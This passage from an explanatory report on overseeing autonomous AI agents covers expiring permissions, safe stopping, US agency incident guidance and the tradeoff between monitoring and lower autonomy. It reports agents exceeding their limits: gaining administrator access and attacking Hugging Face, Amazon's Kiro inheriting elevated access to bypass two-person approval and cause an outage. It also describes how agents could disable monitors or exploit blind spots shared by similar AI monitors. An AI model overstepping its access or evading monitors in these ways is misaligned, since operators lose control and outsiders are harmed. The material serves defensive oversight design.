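Operators should also be able to intervene at several levels. Wang and colleagues found that users mostly had a choice between full operation and none. When the design company Figma found that its AI tool kept producing copies of an Apple app, it switched the whole feature off. An operator who can withdraw one tool, pause one run or stop one kind of work will hesitate less than one who can only stop everything. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Pausing broadly first makes sense when nobody yet knows how far a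 problem extends.

If nobody answers an alert, the work should stop. Suppose pausing a run costs $2,000, and letting a real failure continue until morning costs $100,000. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2%. Even for the simple monitor, where one alert in 12 is genuine, that chance is about 8%. The work should also stop if the monitor stops reporting, since otherwise an agent could escape supervision by disabling it.

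### Permissions that run out

Agents usually continue until someone stops them, but an agent with an expiring permission must stop after a fixed time unless a person or a trusted system renews it. A naval mine that becomes harmless an hour after its crew leaves works this way. If a permission lasts ten minutes and renewals stop for any reason, the agent can do harm for at most ten more minutes.

Expiry also deals with authority that outlives its purpose. Wang and colleagues count 44 incidents of this kind, 28 of them with highly autonomous systems. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took over an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. That access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must approve a change, and it took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. A time limit alone might not have helped, because the engineer's access may still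 have been valid. Kiro needed its own, narrower permission that covered only that bug and expired when the work was done.

If 3,000 agents each need their permissions renewed every ten minutes, someone has to make 300 decisions a minute, more than twice what 70 people can manage at 30 seconds each. Those 70 people could renew each permission about once every 21 minutes, with no time for anything else. Most renewals therefore have to be automatic. But a system that renews everything on schedule protects only against lost contact, because an agent with an unnoticed fault will still have its permissions renewed. Each renewal should depend on fresh checks, such as whether the monitor is working, whether the agent's spending is under its limit and whether anyone has an open alert about it.

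Short permissions also cause unnecessary stops. If 1% of renewal messages get lost, an agent that needs one every ten minutes will stop this way about 1.4 times a day. Having it stop only after two missed messages in a row cuts this to about once in 70 days, provided the losses are unrelated, but an agent out of contact can then run for 20 minutes.

None of this is safe unless the agent can stop safely. For a vehicle under ice or a car with someone beneath it, the usual default can be the worst choice. Software has the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record as soon as it has copied it. If its permission expires halfway, each database holds only half the records. If it instead copies everything, checks the copy and only then deletes the old records, it can stop at any moment before the deletion without losing anything. The operator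 has to arrange the work this way in advance, because nobody can make an action reversible after it has destroyed the original.

An aircraft in flight, or an agent that runs part of a hospital, cannot safely just stop. It needs a simpler backup controller, with its own power and its own source of information, that can take over and bring things to a safe state. Operators should be reluctant to give an agent that kind of work without such a backup.

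### What American agencies recommend

NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. NIST is the US standards institute, the NSA is an intelligence agency with a cybersecurity arm, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. They use "super intelligence" to mean the most capable AI systems. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test such agents on long tasks with little supervision.

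Many of the agencies' recommendations match the requirements above. The agencies want operators to give agents only the access a task needs, to use machines once and then discard them, and to confine agents to intended communication channels. Network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, ideally to approved addresses only. Operators should decide beforehand how to respond to defined situations and build systems that enforce those responses automatically. They should also assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. OpenAI's shared package store would not have met several of these recommendations.

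The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later practices. The agencies advise operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misbehaviour, and to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. They also suggest planting canaries, decoys that an agent would come across only if it had gone beyond its limits. A good decoy causes very few false alarms because nothing legitimate touches it, but it catches only the agents that happen to find it.

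The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits, and they separately define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable risk of one. By the first definition, OpenAI's agents had already caused an incident in June, when they gained administrator access to the package store. The definition excludes the actions of agents that an attacker has manipulated, because those actions count as instructed. It would therefore probably exclude a case in Wang and colleagues' collection, in which a request worded as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. An operator still has to detect and stop such an agent, and may not know until later whether anyone manipulated it.

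The practices are voluntary, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores for incidents to future work. Until shared scores exist, each company decides for itself which alerts are serious. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders to report problems, but because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to a warning. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries had already issued guidance on adopting AI agents in May, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overlooks when it calls the newer document the first government effort of its kind to help designers and deployers with the risks of such agents.

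### More monitoring or less autonomy

The agencies and the large developers mostly want to keep capable agents and monitor them better. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked, argue instead that the risk to people rises as people hand over more control, and that developers should not build agents able to write and run their own code without predefined limits. They prefer systems over which a person keeps some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

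That example supports relying on human judgement, but it supports having independent evidence at least as much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a person in control but no second source of evidence for comparison.

Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their kinds of failure at both levels of autonomy, which complicates the case for less autonomy. A more closely supervised system still fails, though in different ways. Approval steps can fail too, because an agent can skip them or inherit someone's right to approve, and people can fall into approving everything. Wang and colleagues object only to treating approval steps or lower autonomy as sufficient.

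Much of the disagreement fades once autonomy is divided into two parts: how long an agent works between human decisions and what it can do in that time. Shortening the intervals takes up people's attention, which is scarce and unreliable, while limiting what the agent can do takes none. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that couldn't make payments would have returned a list, however long it had run unsupervised. But it would also be less useful to people who wanted it to buy the eggs.

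OpenAI estimates that its monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it covers, while Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Even the higher cost may be reasonable for work that could harm outsiders, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that sorts one person's holiday photographs. Companies that monitor all their agents equally will therefore be tempted to use cheap monitoring for all of them, including those that could do harm.

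Monitoring also invades privacy, because a monitor that reads an agent's whole record reads the emails, medical questions and company files that the agent handled. To protect privacy in Anthropic's study, its staff did not read users' conversations, so they could not check by hand whether Claude had classified them correctly. An operator can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by having a program read the records first, giving people access only after an alert, and deleting ordinary records after a set period. However, early deletion limits how far back a later review can search.

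The most serious technical objection concerns AI monitors that share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of failures. But if 5% of failures are a kind neither can recognise, perhaps because the same company trained both on similar data, both miss about 5.3%. A third monitor of the same type lowers this only to about 5.0%. An agent that knows how the monitors work could do better than chance at finding that 5%.

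The second monitor should therefore be of a different kind. A spending limit, a decoy file or a count of messages leaving the network can catch an agent that has persuaded every AI reviewer to let it proceed, because none of them relies on interpreting what the agent writes. Complaints from outsiders are also independent and were the first warning in several of the cases in the table, but they arrive only after an agent has affected someone.

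Some agents need broad abilities to do their work. OpenAI's July agents had to be free to attempt hacking, but the company could have restricted their environment by giving each agent its own copy of the software packages it needed, on a machine with no route to the internet.
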